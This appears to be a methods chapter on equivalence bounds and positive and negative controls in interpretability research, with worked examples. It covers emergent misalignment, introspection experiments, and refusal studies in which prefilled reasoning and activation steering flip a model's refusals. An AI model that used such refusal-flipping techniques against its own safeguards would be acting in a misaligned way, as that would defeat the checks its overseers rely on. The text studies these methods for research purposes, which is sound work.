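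The smallest margin within which a study can reliably establish equivalence is often larger than people expect. If the true effect is zero, 80% power requires a margin of about 2.93 standard errors. With the flattery judge, a margin of 10 real points needs about 1,710 responses per arm, slightly more than the 1,560 needed to detect an effect of that size. A margin of 5 points needs about 6,850 per arm if the true effect is zero, but about 13,700 if it is 2 points, because the estimate will usually land closer to one end of the margin.

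*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses TOST to compare linear probes with small neural-network probes across ten language models. With only ten differences, one per model, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.645. The margin is 0.03 on a correlation scale, twice a tolerance the paper had already used for comparing layers.

### Choosing the margin

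The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise she could look at an interval from −6 to 26 and decide that only effects above 27 points matter.

The margin is best based on the decision the result will inform. If a developer would not ablate a feature to reduce flattery by less than 5 points, the margin should be 5 points. With a J of 0.5, the measured interval then has to fit within 2.5 points of zero.

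Published margins often have weaker justifications. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points for differences among its eight top-scoring models. Those models were 30 to 48 points away from another group, so a 5-point difference seemed negligible for choosing a model. This is reasonable for that choice, but a difference can still matter when it is much smaller than another.

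*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set an equivalence margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. A margin based on standard deviations depends on how noisy the measurement is, as well as on how large a difference matters. A noisier judge spreads the scores out more, which widens the margin and lets larger real differences count as equivalent.

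Critics of equivalence testing object that margins are arbitrary and can determine the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) provides an example. It tests whether language models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks reach the same loss (a measure of prediction error) when they route tokens in different ways. Five of the ten pairs compared were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

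The widest margin the paper reports, 0.05, is large enough to count a detectable difference as equivalence. The paper uses a simpler router as a control, to show that its measurements can detect a difference. This router's loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best of the others, with a 90% interval from −0.041 to −0.025. The whole interval lies within 0.05 of zero, so with this margin the control would have counted as equivalent too.

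Reporting several margins, as these last three papers do, lets readers see how much the choice matters. Another reply is to report the tightest margin that the data support, which *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in its test of what models can report about their own computation. This bound is the end of the 90% interval farther from zero:

$$m_{\min} = |\hat\Delta| + 1.645 \times SE.$$

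For the flattery experiment, it is about 26 real points. The result therefore rules out a 30-point effect of the feature but leaves open whether there is a 5-point effect.

Reporting the tightest bound prevents a researcher from picking a convenient margin, but someone still has to judge whether the bound is small enough. Setting a margin in advance also commits her to a sample size. If she plans only to report whatever bound she gets, she may stop at 200 responses and publish a bound too wide to be useful.

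### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Unlike a p-value, it can provide evidence for the null. Multiplying it by the prior odds of the hypotheses gives their odds after seeing the data. By a common convention, a factor between 1/3 and 3 is too weak to support either hypothesis.

To calculate one, the researcher has to state how large the effect would be if it existed. The answer changes the result. Suppose that the flattery experiment shows its average gap of 5 points:

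- If the alternative is an effect of exactly 10 real points, the data favour an effect by 1.6 to 1.
- If the alternative is a normal distribution of effects around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, they favour no effect by 1.1 to 1.
- If the standard deviation is 20 points, they favour no effect by 1.5 to 1.

All of these are weak, so the result is again inconclusive. The wider alternative does worse because it spreads its probability over large effects that the data make unlikely. A researcher could therefore get support for the null by making the alternative implausibly wide, much as she could conclude equivalence by setting too wide a margin.

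Bayes factors and equivalence tests can disagree without either being wrong, because they usually address different hypotheses. Suppose a huge experiment estimates an effect of 1 point with a standard error of 0.25. The Bayes factor with the 10-point alternative favours an effect by about 74 to 1, while the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points gives a bounded null. The effect is almost certainly real but too small to matter.

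The opposite can happen in a smaller experiment. An estimate of zero with a standard error of 5 real points favours no effect by about 4 to 1 over the 20-point alternative, but the 90% interval runs from −8 to 8, so an effect of 7 points is still possible. The interval is more useful for deciding whether the experiment could have missed an important effect. The researcher could also calculate a Bayes factor for effects inside the margin against effects outside it, but she would need both a margin and a distribution of effects.

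### Equivalence bands for persona directions

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied why a model trained on narrowly bad material, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. One experiment tested whether an edit to the model's weights could remove this general misalignment without removing the model's ability to portray a bad character. If the two were separable, the edit should have reduced misalignment much more than the ability.

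Nadaf fixed a margin of 0.4 standard deviations before the run and required the 95% interval for the difference to fit inside it. The interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, so the result was a bounded null. But this calculation treated 195 test items as independent, although they came from 75 distinct prompts. When Nadaf recalculated with the prompt as the unit of analysis, the interval no longer fit inside the margin.

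The original minimum detectable effect was 0.335 standard deviations. If the items for each prompt carried no more information than a single item, it would rise to about 0.54, well outside the margin. With the unit of analysis corrected, the same data could no longer support the bound, so Nadaf withdrew it and claimed only that the experiment had not found a difference.

In another experiment, Nadaf tested whether several kinds of bad data reinforce each other by training a model on four kinds together and comparing it with a merger of four separately trained models. Joint training raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) more than merging did, with an interval from 9.3 to 16.0. The whole interval is below the margin of 47.3 nats, which was set at 40% of the rise that a single kind of data produces.

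By the definitions used here, this is a bounded null, because the effect is real but too small to matter. Nadaf agrees that the effect is too small, but also writes that the interval is too wide to fit inside the margin because some of the comparison models were trained only once. The reported interval fits easily, so Nadaf's more cautious reading makes sense only if that interval greatly understates how much results vary between training runs.

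### Exclusion bounds for a new judge

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined what happens when a newer version replaces a language-model judge. They had old and new versions score the same research proposals and tested possible explanations for the differences. For each null result, they report the tightest bound and the minimum detectable effect, which they calculate as 2.8 standard errors. The table gives all figures in standard deviations of the scores.

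| Possible effect | Estimate and 95% interval | Tightest bound | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving both versions the same facts narrows the gap between their scores | 0.060 [−0.039, 0.158] | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| Relevant facts narrow the gap more than irrelevant ones | −0.088 [−0.190, 0.012] | 0.174 | 0.144 |
| Revising a proposal with a judge's feedback helps more than generic revision | 0.062 [−0.174, 0.302] | 0.262 | 0.338 |
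| Listing a proposal's real defects narrows the gap more than listing another's (Mistral models) | −0.082 [−0.493, 0.329] | 0.427 | 0.588 |

Zhang and Yang call these figures exclusion bounds rather than claims of equivalence because they did not set the margins in advance. Their first result rules out effects of 0.143 or more, and readers can decide whether an effect of 0.14 is negligible.

The last two columns show why a minimum detectable effect is a poor substitute for a bound. The minimum detectable effect depends only on the standard error, while the bound also depends on the estimate. In the second row, the experiment had more than 80% power to detect an effect of 0.16 and its result was not significant, but the data do not exclude an effect of that size. The bound exceeds the minimum detectable effect whenever the estimate is more than about 1.16 standard errors from zero. In the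 last row, the estimate is close to zero, so the bound is well below the minimum detectable effect.

That last row was an attempt to replicate an exploratory finding that listing the real defects narrowed the gap by 0.214 (interval 0.059 to 0.368) on two other pairs of judges. The main text reports the replication as null, but an appendix describes it as inconclusive, which is the correct reading. The replication used 33 proposals, and its standard error implies only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.214 with the planned one-sided test. The replication's interval also contains 0.214, so it cannot show that the original finding was false, or even that Mistral's judges behave differently.

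Zhang and Yang also found that a control comparison in the revision experiment looked significant after nine proposals but not in the full sample. With nine proposals, only a very large estimate could have reached significance.

### Detection limits in Outcome Monitors

Three controls in *Outcome Monitors*, including the comparison of localised and generic warnings, found no difference. The paper gives a minimum detectable effect of about 18 percentage points for each. In a related control, adding a list of tools for recovering from the failure raised completion by 11.4 points. An experiment with a minimum detectable effect of 18 points would detect an 11.4-point difference only about 42% of the time.

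The interval, from −11.4 to 6.1 points, is more informative than the figure of 18 points for someone deciding whether to build localised warnings. That person cares mainly about the benefit, and the interval rules out a benefit of more than about 6 points from localising the warning.

The paper relies too much on the minimum detectable effect when interpreting another null result. In a test on retail tasks, agents completed 35 of 50 tasks both with and without the warnings. The minimum detectable effect was about 23 points, and the paper concludes that the result is consistent with any effect below that size. But nine tasks succeeded only with the warnings and nine others only without them, which gives a standard error of about 8.5 points and a 95% interval of roughly ±17 points. A 20-point effect would be hard to reconcile with these data, even though the experiment could easily have failed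 to detect an effect of that size.

The narrowest interval, ±5.3 points, comes from runs in which no tool had failed. Agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the monitor. But the monitor's false alarms turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures. A narrow interval around an average effect of zero therefore does not rule out effects on individual tasks that cancel out.

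## Checking that the verifier could have detected the effect

An equivalence test can rule out a difference in what the verifier measures, but it provides little evidence about the model if the measurement could not have changed. Suppose we expand the flattery experiment to 20,000 independent responses per arm and measure a gap of exactly zero. The standard error is 0.5 measured points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 1 measured points. Dividing by J gives about −2 to 2 points of real flattery. This is within the 5-point margin, so the result is a bounded null, but that conclusion could still be wrong for three reasons.

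The judge may not detect the kind of flattery that the feature controls. Suppose that 30% of the flattering replies agree with a false claim by the user, and that the judge flags a quarter of these, the same rate at which it flags honest replies. It flags about 96% of the other flattering replies, so its overall sensitivity is still 0.75. If ablation stops the model from agreeing with false claims, the true rate of flattery falls from 50% to 35%, but the measured rate stays at 50%.

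The outcome may also be near its floor or ceiling. An ablation that lowers flattery from 50% to 40% cuts the odds of flattery by a third. The same cut in the odds lowers the rate only to 97% on prompts where the model flatters 98% of the time, and only to 1.3% on prompts where it flatters 2% of the time.

Finally, the ablation may have failed. The code may edit the wrong layer, or the model may hold a second copy of the information.

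### Positive and negative controls

Each way the measurement could fail needs its own control. A positive control is a case with a known effect, which shows whether the measurement can detect one. A negative control is a case constructed to have no effect, which shows the results the measurement gives without one.

| Possible failure | Control | Result if all is well |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misses this kind of flattery | Give the judge pairs of replies that differ only in that kind of flattery | It flags the flattering versions more often |
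| The outcome has no room to fall | Instruct the normal model not to flatter, on the same prompts | The measured rate falls |
| The ablation left the information in place | Train a new probe on the ablated activations | The probe does no better than guessing |
| Any damage to the model looks like an effect | Ablate random directions of the same size | The measured rate barely changes |

The instruction tests the judge and the prompts together. If the measured rate doesn't fall, the researcher needs the pairs of replies to find out whether the problem is the judge, the prompts, or a model that didn't follow the instruction.

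A positive control should be about as large as the effect she cares about. Even a judge with a J of 0.1 would detect an instruction that cuts flattery from 50% to 5%, because it would report a drop of 4.5 points, nine times the standard error. But the same judge would report a 5-point effect as half a point. She can dilute the control by giving the instruction for only one response in ten, which produces a true drop of 4.5 points. The diluted control tests the calculated minimum detectable effect empirically.

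The number of negative controls also matters. If $r$ of $N$ random directions have at least as large an effect as the real one, the p-value is $(r+1)/(N+1)$. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/21$, or about 0.048.

### A positive control that looked random

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures from a research programme on how language models refuse harmful requests. The evidence comes from one author's work on four open models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of them. The list includes only failures that somebody caught, so we can't tell from it how many the checks missed.

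One measurement tested whether the direction for refusing a request lies inside a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. The score is the fraction of a direction's length that remains after projection onto the subspace, so it is 1 for a direction inside the subspace and 0 for a perpendicular one. A low score for refusal would suggest that the model represents refusal separately from moral content.

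The positive control used held-out moral directions, which should score high. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last token before the reply, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions, drawn to match the spread of the model's activations, was 0.557. The measurement could not distinguish even moral directions from random ones, so a low score for refusal would have been uninformative.

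The cause was that activations at this token vary in few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson estimates the effective number with the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes of the activations. It was 14.7 here, compared with 40 or more in the text of the request. A random direction in $d$ equally important dimensions typically scores about $\sqrt{3/d}$ against a three-dimensional subspace. That is 0.45 for a $d$ of 14.7, and at most 0.27 for a $d$ of 40 or more.

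In places, Reblitz-Richardson writes that the positive control scored lower than random directions. This is a little too strong, because 0.557 is the cutoff for the top 5% of random directions, and the control scored about the same as a typical one. But that result is still enough to invalidate the measurement.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension held 59% of the variance, so nearly all random directions drawn to match the activations pointed along it. Their 95th percentile score was 0.92, close to the maximum, so hardly any real direction could have stood out. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39. But rescaling can also flatten real structure, and on one measurement it led to the opposite conclusion from removing the dominant dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that such a case needs a different prompt format or token position, not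 a different correction.

A low participation ratio is only a warning that the verifier may miss an effect. GPT-OSS-20B also had a low ratio at the corresponding token, but its moral directions scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for random directions. The positive control tests more directly whether the verifier could have detected the effect.

### Floors and ceilings

Reblitz-Richardson gave OLMo and Llama-3.1-8B harmful and harmless versions of the same requests, copied activations from one version into the model's processing of the other, and measured the change in a refusal score. In OLMo the changes were consistent, with an average of −0.083. In Llama they went in both directions, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31, which made the intervention look broken.

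The intervention was not broken, because it shifted Llama's moral judgements consistently. This positive control could not show whether refusal was at its ceiling or did not depend on the copied activations. Other evidence pointed to a ceiling. Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, and removing harmful content, which gives refusal room to fall, had consistent effects when activations were copied at earlier layers.

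The planned analysis compared what share of the full effect a smaller intervention could reproduce, for refusal and for judgement. Each share should lie between 0 and 1, but the interval for the comparison ran from −2.3 to 4.9. The denominator of the refusal share is the full effect on refusal, which is close to zero at the ceiling. More data would give a more precise estimate of that effect, but dividing by it would still be unstable. Reblitz-Richardson calculated from saved data that no feasible sample size would narrow the interval enough, and cancelled a larger run.

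#### Zero flips out of seven

A ceiling can also produce an estimate that looks perfectly precise. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Reblitz-Richardson started this reasoning with text arguing that the request was acceptable, the model still refused all 7 requests it had previously refused. When the text argued that the request was harmful, the model refused all 7 harmless requests. A score for this asymmetry reached its maximum of 1.0, with a bootstrap interval of zero width.

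The interval had no width because the bootstrap resamples the data, and every resample of seven zeros is seven zeros. To find what 0 of 7 really rules out, solve for the flip rate $p$ at which seven failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^7 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.35.$$

This is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. Reblitz-Richardson gives about 43%, using the rule of three, which approximates the bound as $3/n$. This works well for large samples but is too high for seven. Under either bound, the result was compatible with flipping a third of the refusals.

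Reblitz-Richardson then tried openings ranging from weak to strong. The strong ones flipped 6 of 10 refused requests, and 5 of the same 10 when repeated. If the requests are independent, the difference between 0 of 7 and 6 of 10 is unlikely to be chance alone (p ≈ 0.03 by Fisher's exact test). GPT-OSS normally refused these requests too, so the original openings were probably too weak to overcome a firm refusal.

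The usual remedy for a ceiling effect is to choose prompts on which the outcome occurs about half the time. That was hardly possible here, because GPT-OSS refused most requests either almost always or almost never, and only 5.6% fell in between. Varying the strength of the intervention is a good alternative, and would also work for a model that flatters on almost every prompt.

#### A measurement stuck at its floor

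*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an attempt to audit SHAPE, a method that tracks how many different interpretations of a problem a model works through in its written reasoning. The audit tested whether SHAPE's scores could distinguish real reasoning from nonsense, such as the same steps in a shuffled order. It used a 7-billion-parameter model to label the reasoning because the 27-billion-parameter model SHAPE normally uses did not fit on the available hardware.

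The smaller model found only 1.0 to 1.3 interpretations on average in every condition. The audit's positive control joined two separate solutions to the same problem, which guaranteed a fresh start in the middle, and gave an AUROC of 0.39. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Without the positive control, the AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.59 for the nonsense reasoning might have looked like evidence that SHAPE cannot recognise nonsense. Since the smaller model also missed the fresh starts, the study rightly called the audit inconclusive.

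### Interventions that leave the target in place

Researchers often test whether a model uses some piece of information by training a probe to find it, deleting the probe's direction, and seeing whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the deletion often removes very little. Jiang trained small networks of several types on three tasks. One task was parity, in which the network reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

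After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the remaining activations. For parity in a Mamba network (an alternative to the transformer), probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after. For tracking the depth of nested brackets in a transformer, it was 1.000 both times. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

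For example, a network might store a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy. If the network also uses the second copy, its performance won't change, even though it needs $y$. A near-zero drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the network can do without $y$, and a large drop doesn't show that it can't, because it may only mean that the network relied on the first copy. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe read the depth as well as before.

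Jiang instead keeps deleting directions and training new probes until no linear probe beats guessing. Deleting many directions does damage by itself, so a second run deletes the same number of random directions. The table gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the network's accuracy above chance, for parity and for a task about combining permutations.

| What Jiang deleted | Share of accuracy lost |
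|---|---|
| The probe's single direction | 0% to 4.9% |
| Up to 100 directions found by successive probes | 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network |
| The same number of random directions | 0% to 3.9% |

By this test, the networks did depend on information that had seemed irrelevant when only single directions were deleted. The contrast may be less sharp than the table suggests, because an appendix reports drops of 19% and 32% from deleting a single direction in two of the parity networks. Many of the larger deletions also did not remove all of the information. In one type of network, new probes could still decode parity with 86% accuracy on average after 100 of the 128 directions were deleted. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions caused drops of between 31% and 64%, so Jiang compares the two kinds of deletion at 32 directions instead.

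One null result did pass this check. In one of the four Mamba networks trained on parity, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's score to 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, but the network performed as well as before. The network evidently did not need parity to be linearly readable at that layer, although the information could have survived in a form that linear probes miss.

An intervention can also come too late in the network to have much effect. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on Llama, removing harmful content changed the refusal score by −0.20 at layer 14 but only −0.014 at layer 16, apparently because whether the model would refuse was already determined by then. Based on measurements at layer 16, Llama, unlike OLMo, had seemed possible to push towards refusal but not away from it. Moving to layer 12 reduced the difference in this asymmetry between the two models from 1.03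 to 0.26.

Software can cause the same problem without any error message. Jiang points out that a Mamba block returns its own output and the running total from earlier blocks separately. A researcher who trains the probe on one and edits the other is not testing what the probe found.

### Signals that appear where there should be none

Positive controls protect against missing real effects, and negative controls against reporting false ones. The simplest negative control in interpretability is a network that has learned nothing.

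Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and score the descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

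They also ran the trained models with each input token's representation replaced by random noise, so that the same word was represented differently every time. Scores fell to about chance. This second control shows that the scorer was responding to regularities in the text rather than approving every description. Those regularities remain when the weights are randomized but are lost when the inputs are.

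A feature of a random network may fire whenever a particular word appears, and "fires on this word" is then an accurate description. The feature can therefore get a high autointerpretability score without this being evidence that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that feature activity was spread over a wider range of tokens in the later layers of trained models, while features of random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find anything in trained models.

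#### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" activity with a standard analysis. They had tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They list published cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods produced plausible explanations of random networks.

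In their own example, a randomly initialised BERT, a language model, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance on sentences not used to train it.

The analogy is imperfect. Correcting for multiple tests was enough for the salmon because its scans contained no information about the photographs. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, and some words are more common in positive reviews. Its signal can therefore be real and repeatable, and more data may only make it more significant.

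Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to networks with randomised weights and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They still call it "a very low bar". Several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well, and all of them may outperform those found in a randomised network.

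#### Random directions and shuffled descriptions

The right negative control depends on the claim. To test whether a particular direction affects behaviour, the right control is a random direction of the same length. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering Llama along a direction for harmfulness flipped 23% of its replies between refusing and complying. In a later test with 20 random directions as controls, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies. The random directions flipped far more, with 95th percentiles of 61% and 83% at two strengths. Most replies were close to the boundary, so almost any strong push could flip them. The share of flips was therefore not evidence about harmfulness.

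The control for the claim that a scorer uses a feature's description is to give it another feature's description instead. Chen's rule for Neuronpedia beat the language-model scorers without reading any descriptions, and other scoring data has similar shortcuts. The current default settings in delphi, a public scoring package, mark token 24 in every example where the feature is inactive, but in only 4.3% of those where it is active. A rule that answers "yes" when that token is unmarked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

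Shuffling the descriptions removes only the information that the scorer is supposed to use and leaves such shortcuts in place. To remove the position shortcut too, Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points. On these passages, the predictions of Jev, a commercial scorer, had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' real activity when Jev was given the right descriptions, and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. So both scorers use the descriptions, which a high score on the original data would not have shown.

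Chen also tested whether the position shortcut changes which features score highest, and did not find that it does. As Chen acknowledges, this test had no positive control, so it might have missed a partial change in the ranking.

Experiments in which models report changes to their own activations use sham trials, with no change to report, for the same purpose.

### Why passing negative controls is not enough

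A method can reject every negative control because the controls are too easy. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested a criterion for deciding whether a fitted map correctly translates one model's activations into another's. The criterion accepts a map if it predicts the second model's activations well enough, or if the two sets of activations are similar overall by a standard measure called linear CKA. The criterion rejected all of the first negative controls but accepted 12 of the 20 harder ones that replaced them.

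One of the harder controls was the fitted map with a random rotation added. The rotation destroys the translation but leaves CKA unchanged, because CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so more data cannot help it detect the rotation. A better test changes the first model's activations, uses the map to transfer that change to the second model, and checks whether both models' outputs respond in the same way. This test rejected every control and accepted the real map in all four pairs of models.

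The study gives an even simpler example from physics. Scientists often try to describe a complicated system with fewer variables, and one requirement is that the variables' future values can be predicted from their current ones. A description that sets every variable to zero meets this requirement perfectly. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contains no information about any of them.

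Even when a verifier rejects reasonable negative controls, we learn little about the candidates it accepts. The study labelled each sparse-autoencoder feature with the next token most over-represented where the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as usual. All 16 negative controls, which included random directions, scrambled features and noisy copies of real features, failed this test.

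The study then took the 600 features with the strongest labels, from two layers in each of two Pythia models, and ablated them one at a time. A label counted as supported if ablation harmed the model's prediction of the labelled token significantly more than its predictions of other tokens. Among the 405 features with enough data and suitable controls, 45% had support, compared with 0.5% of control features that were similarly active but had other labels. The labels therefore contain information about what the features do, but some labels that passed the first test failed the second.

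The ablation test can also miss real effects, so it needs its own positive control. The study used directions that should strongly affect the probability of the labelled token. In the larger model, removing these directions often had the wrong effect, so the control could not validate the test. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the control directions and supported 40% of the feature labels. If it detects real feature effects at the same rate, the corrected share of supported labels is 0.40/0.90, or about 44%, so missed effects would explain little of the shortfall. But the control directions were chosen for their strong influence on the token, and the test may miss weaker effects more often.

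The results also depended on the type of intervention. Activating features where they are normally inactive supported 65% of the labels, and at least one of the two interventions, activation or ablation, supported 70%. Many labels that failed the ablation test were therefore not wrong. A feature that fails both tests may still affect the model in a way that neither test measures.

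## Can language models report changes to their own activations?

If a language model could accurately report what was happening in its own activations, researchers could check their interpretations by asking it. The model's answer would then be a verifier, with a sensitivity and specificity like any other. Several groups have tested this by altering a model's activations and asking whether it detected the change. Some report clear successes and others complete failures, and much of the disagreement comes from how they worded the question and scored the answer.

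### Lindsey's concept-injection experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect thoughts injected into their activations. Lindsey found a direction for a concept such as "bread" by recording a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average over other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the direction at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Another Claude model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect an injected thought before mentioning that concept. Without the requirement on order, the model could have inferred the concept by reading its own output.

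Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey used 50 concepts, so if this means 10 successes in 50 trials, the 95% interval is 11% to 33%. The 20% figure is probably a little high, because he picked the best setting after trying many. Without an injection, the models claimed to detect a thought in none of 100 trials, which puts the false-positive rate below about 3%.

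Those control trials cannot rule out verifier bias, because adding a large vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and trials without a vector would not show this. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the rate of "yes" did not rise. Random vectors had to be stronger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

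It is less clear what the model is detecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in this design. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often labelled these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. A model that passes Lindsey's test may therefore be reacting to any unusual state.

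### No successes in 400 trials

A later attempt to reproduce the result used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the largest openly available Llama model. No answer in 400 injection trials met all four of the original criteria, and 80 control trials produced no false positives. At low injection strengths, the model wrote coherently but did not mention the concept. At high strengths, it named the concept in the middle of gibberish.

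If the 400 trials are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on their average success rate, calculated as for Reblitz-Richardson's seven requests, is 0.75%. This is far below Lindsey's 20%, but his figure is for the best setting he found, while the 400 trials covered 20 combinations of concept, strength and prompt wording. The bounds for smaller groups of trials are therefore a fairer comparison.

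| Trials included | Number | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.75% |
| One strength | 80 | 3.7% |
| One combination of concept, strength and wording | 20 | 14% |

The results from even one combination make a 20% success rate there unlikely, but not a 10% rate. The trials also covered only two concepts, "love" and text in capitals, and more trials with them would reveal little about others, because detection rates vary a lot between concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time and the rest less often.

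The choice of layer may matter most. The attempt mainly used layer 84 of 126, to match the relative depth at which Claude did best, and further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100 also found nothing. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested the same model with 821 concepts at layers 20 to 90. Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of its coherent answers at layer 30, but in only 4.3% at layer 70 and in none of 50 control trials. It named the right concept in 12.9% of coherent answers at layer 30 and in 0.7% at layer 80.

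At a success rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time, or about 25% of the time if half the answers were incoherent, so the two results are compatible. The failed attempt rules out a success rate like Claude's for two concepts at the layers it tested. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama can detect injections at other layers. Their result doesn't show that the choice of layer caused the difference, because the failed attempt also used different concepts, different injection code and a compressed version of the model.

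Their detection rates partly reflect a bias towards answering "yes". At one setting, injections made their other model, Qwen3-235B, claim in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injections more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias explains only part of the effect. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time, which suggests that it detected something unusual but could not identify it.

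### Eight open models and 11,216 pairs

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* set an easier task, in which the model only had to say whether anything had changed. It tested eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model processed a question from an ordinary benchmark, the software altered its activations at layer 16, then prompted it to say whether its computation had changed. Sham trials used the same benchmark question and the same prompt but left the activations unaltered.

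The main measure is AUROC, here the probability that a random intervention trial gets a stronger report of change than a random sham trial, with ties counting as half. If $H$ is the share of "yes" answers in intervention trials and $F$ the share in sham trials, then for yes/no answers

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(H - F).$$

Over 11,216 pairs of intervention and sham trials, $H - F$ was 0.0014, so the AUROC was 0.5007. In an equivalence test, the advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC (p < 0.0001). This is a bounded null as defined here, with a very tight bound.

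However, the bound covers only two of the eight models, since all 11,216 pairs come from Qwen2.5-7B (7,570) and Mistral-7B (3,646). The comparison of all eight has only 508 usable pairs, between 10 and 94 per model. Its pooled result is also at chance, but the results for most individual models are unresolved. A further set of trials, with 1,113 pairs from three models, extended the search to attention heads, sparse-autoencoder features and layers 8 to 31. It also found nothing distinguishable from chance.

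### Why the bound is so tight

The reported bound is surprisingly precise for this amount of data. The tightest margin at the 5% level was 0.11 percentage points, which is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. The standard error is therefore about

$$\frac{0.0011 - 0.0007}{1.645} \approx 0.0002.$$

If every trial had produced a graded score with no ties, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 from $n$ intervention and $n$ sham trials would be about $\sqrt{1/(6n)}$, or 0.004 when $n$ = 11,216. The reported standard error is nearly twenty times smaller.

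Near-constant answers explain the difference. If a model gives the same answer to both trials in a pair, that pair contributes nothing to $H - F$. If $d$ is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ, the standard error of the AUROC is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d/n}$. A standard error of 0.0002 implies that $d$ is about 0.2%, so if the pairs are independent, the answer changed in 20 to 30 of the 11,216 pairs. The difference in rates corresponds to a net 16 changes towards "yes", so perhaps 20 answers changed to "yes" and 4 to "no".

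The models' answers in the smaller comparison fit this explanation. Qwen output "no change" in every trial with a usable answer, whether or not the software had altered anything. Mistral output "change" in 95% of intervention trials and 89% of sham trials.

The standard error is therefore correct, but it is small because the answers almost never changed. The models always gave their most probable answer, so if altering the activations raised the probability Qwen assigned to "yes" from 5% to 30%, it would still say "no" every time. The bound covers the average change in these two models' most probable yes/no answers, under one prompt and at one layer, but not changes in the probability of "yes".

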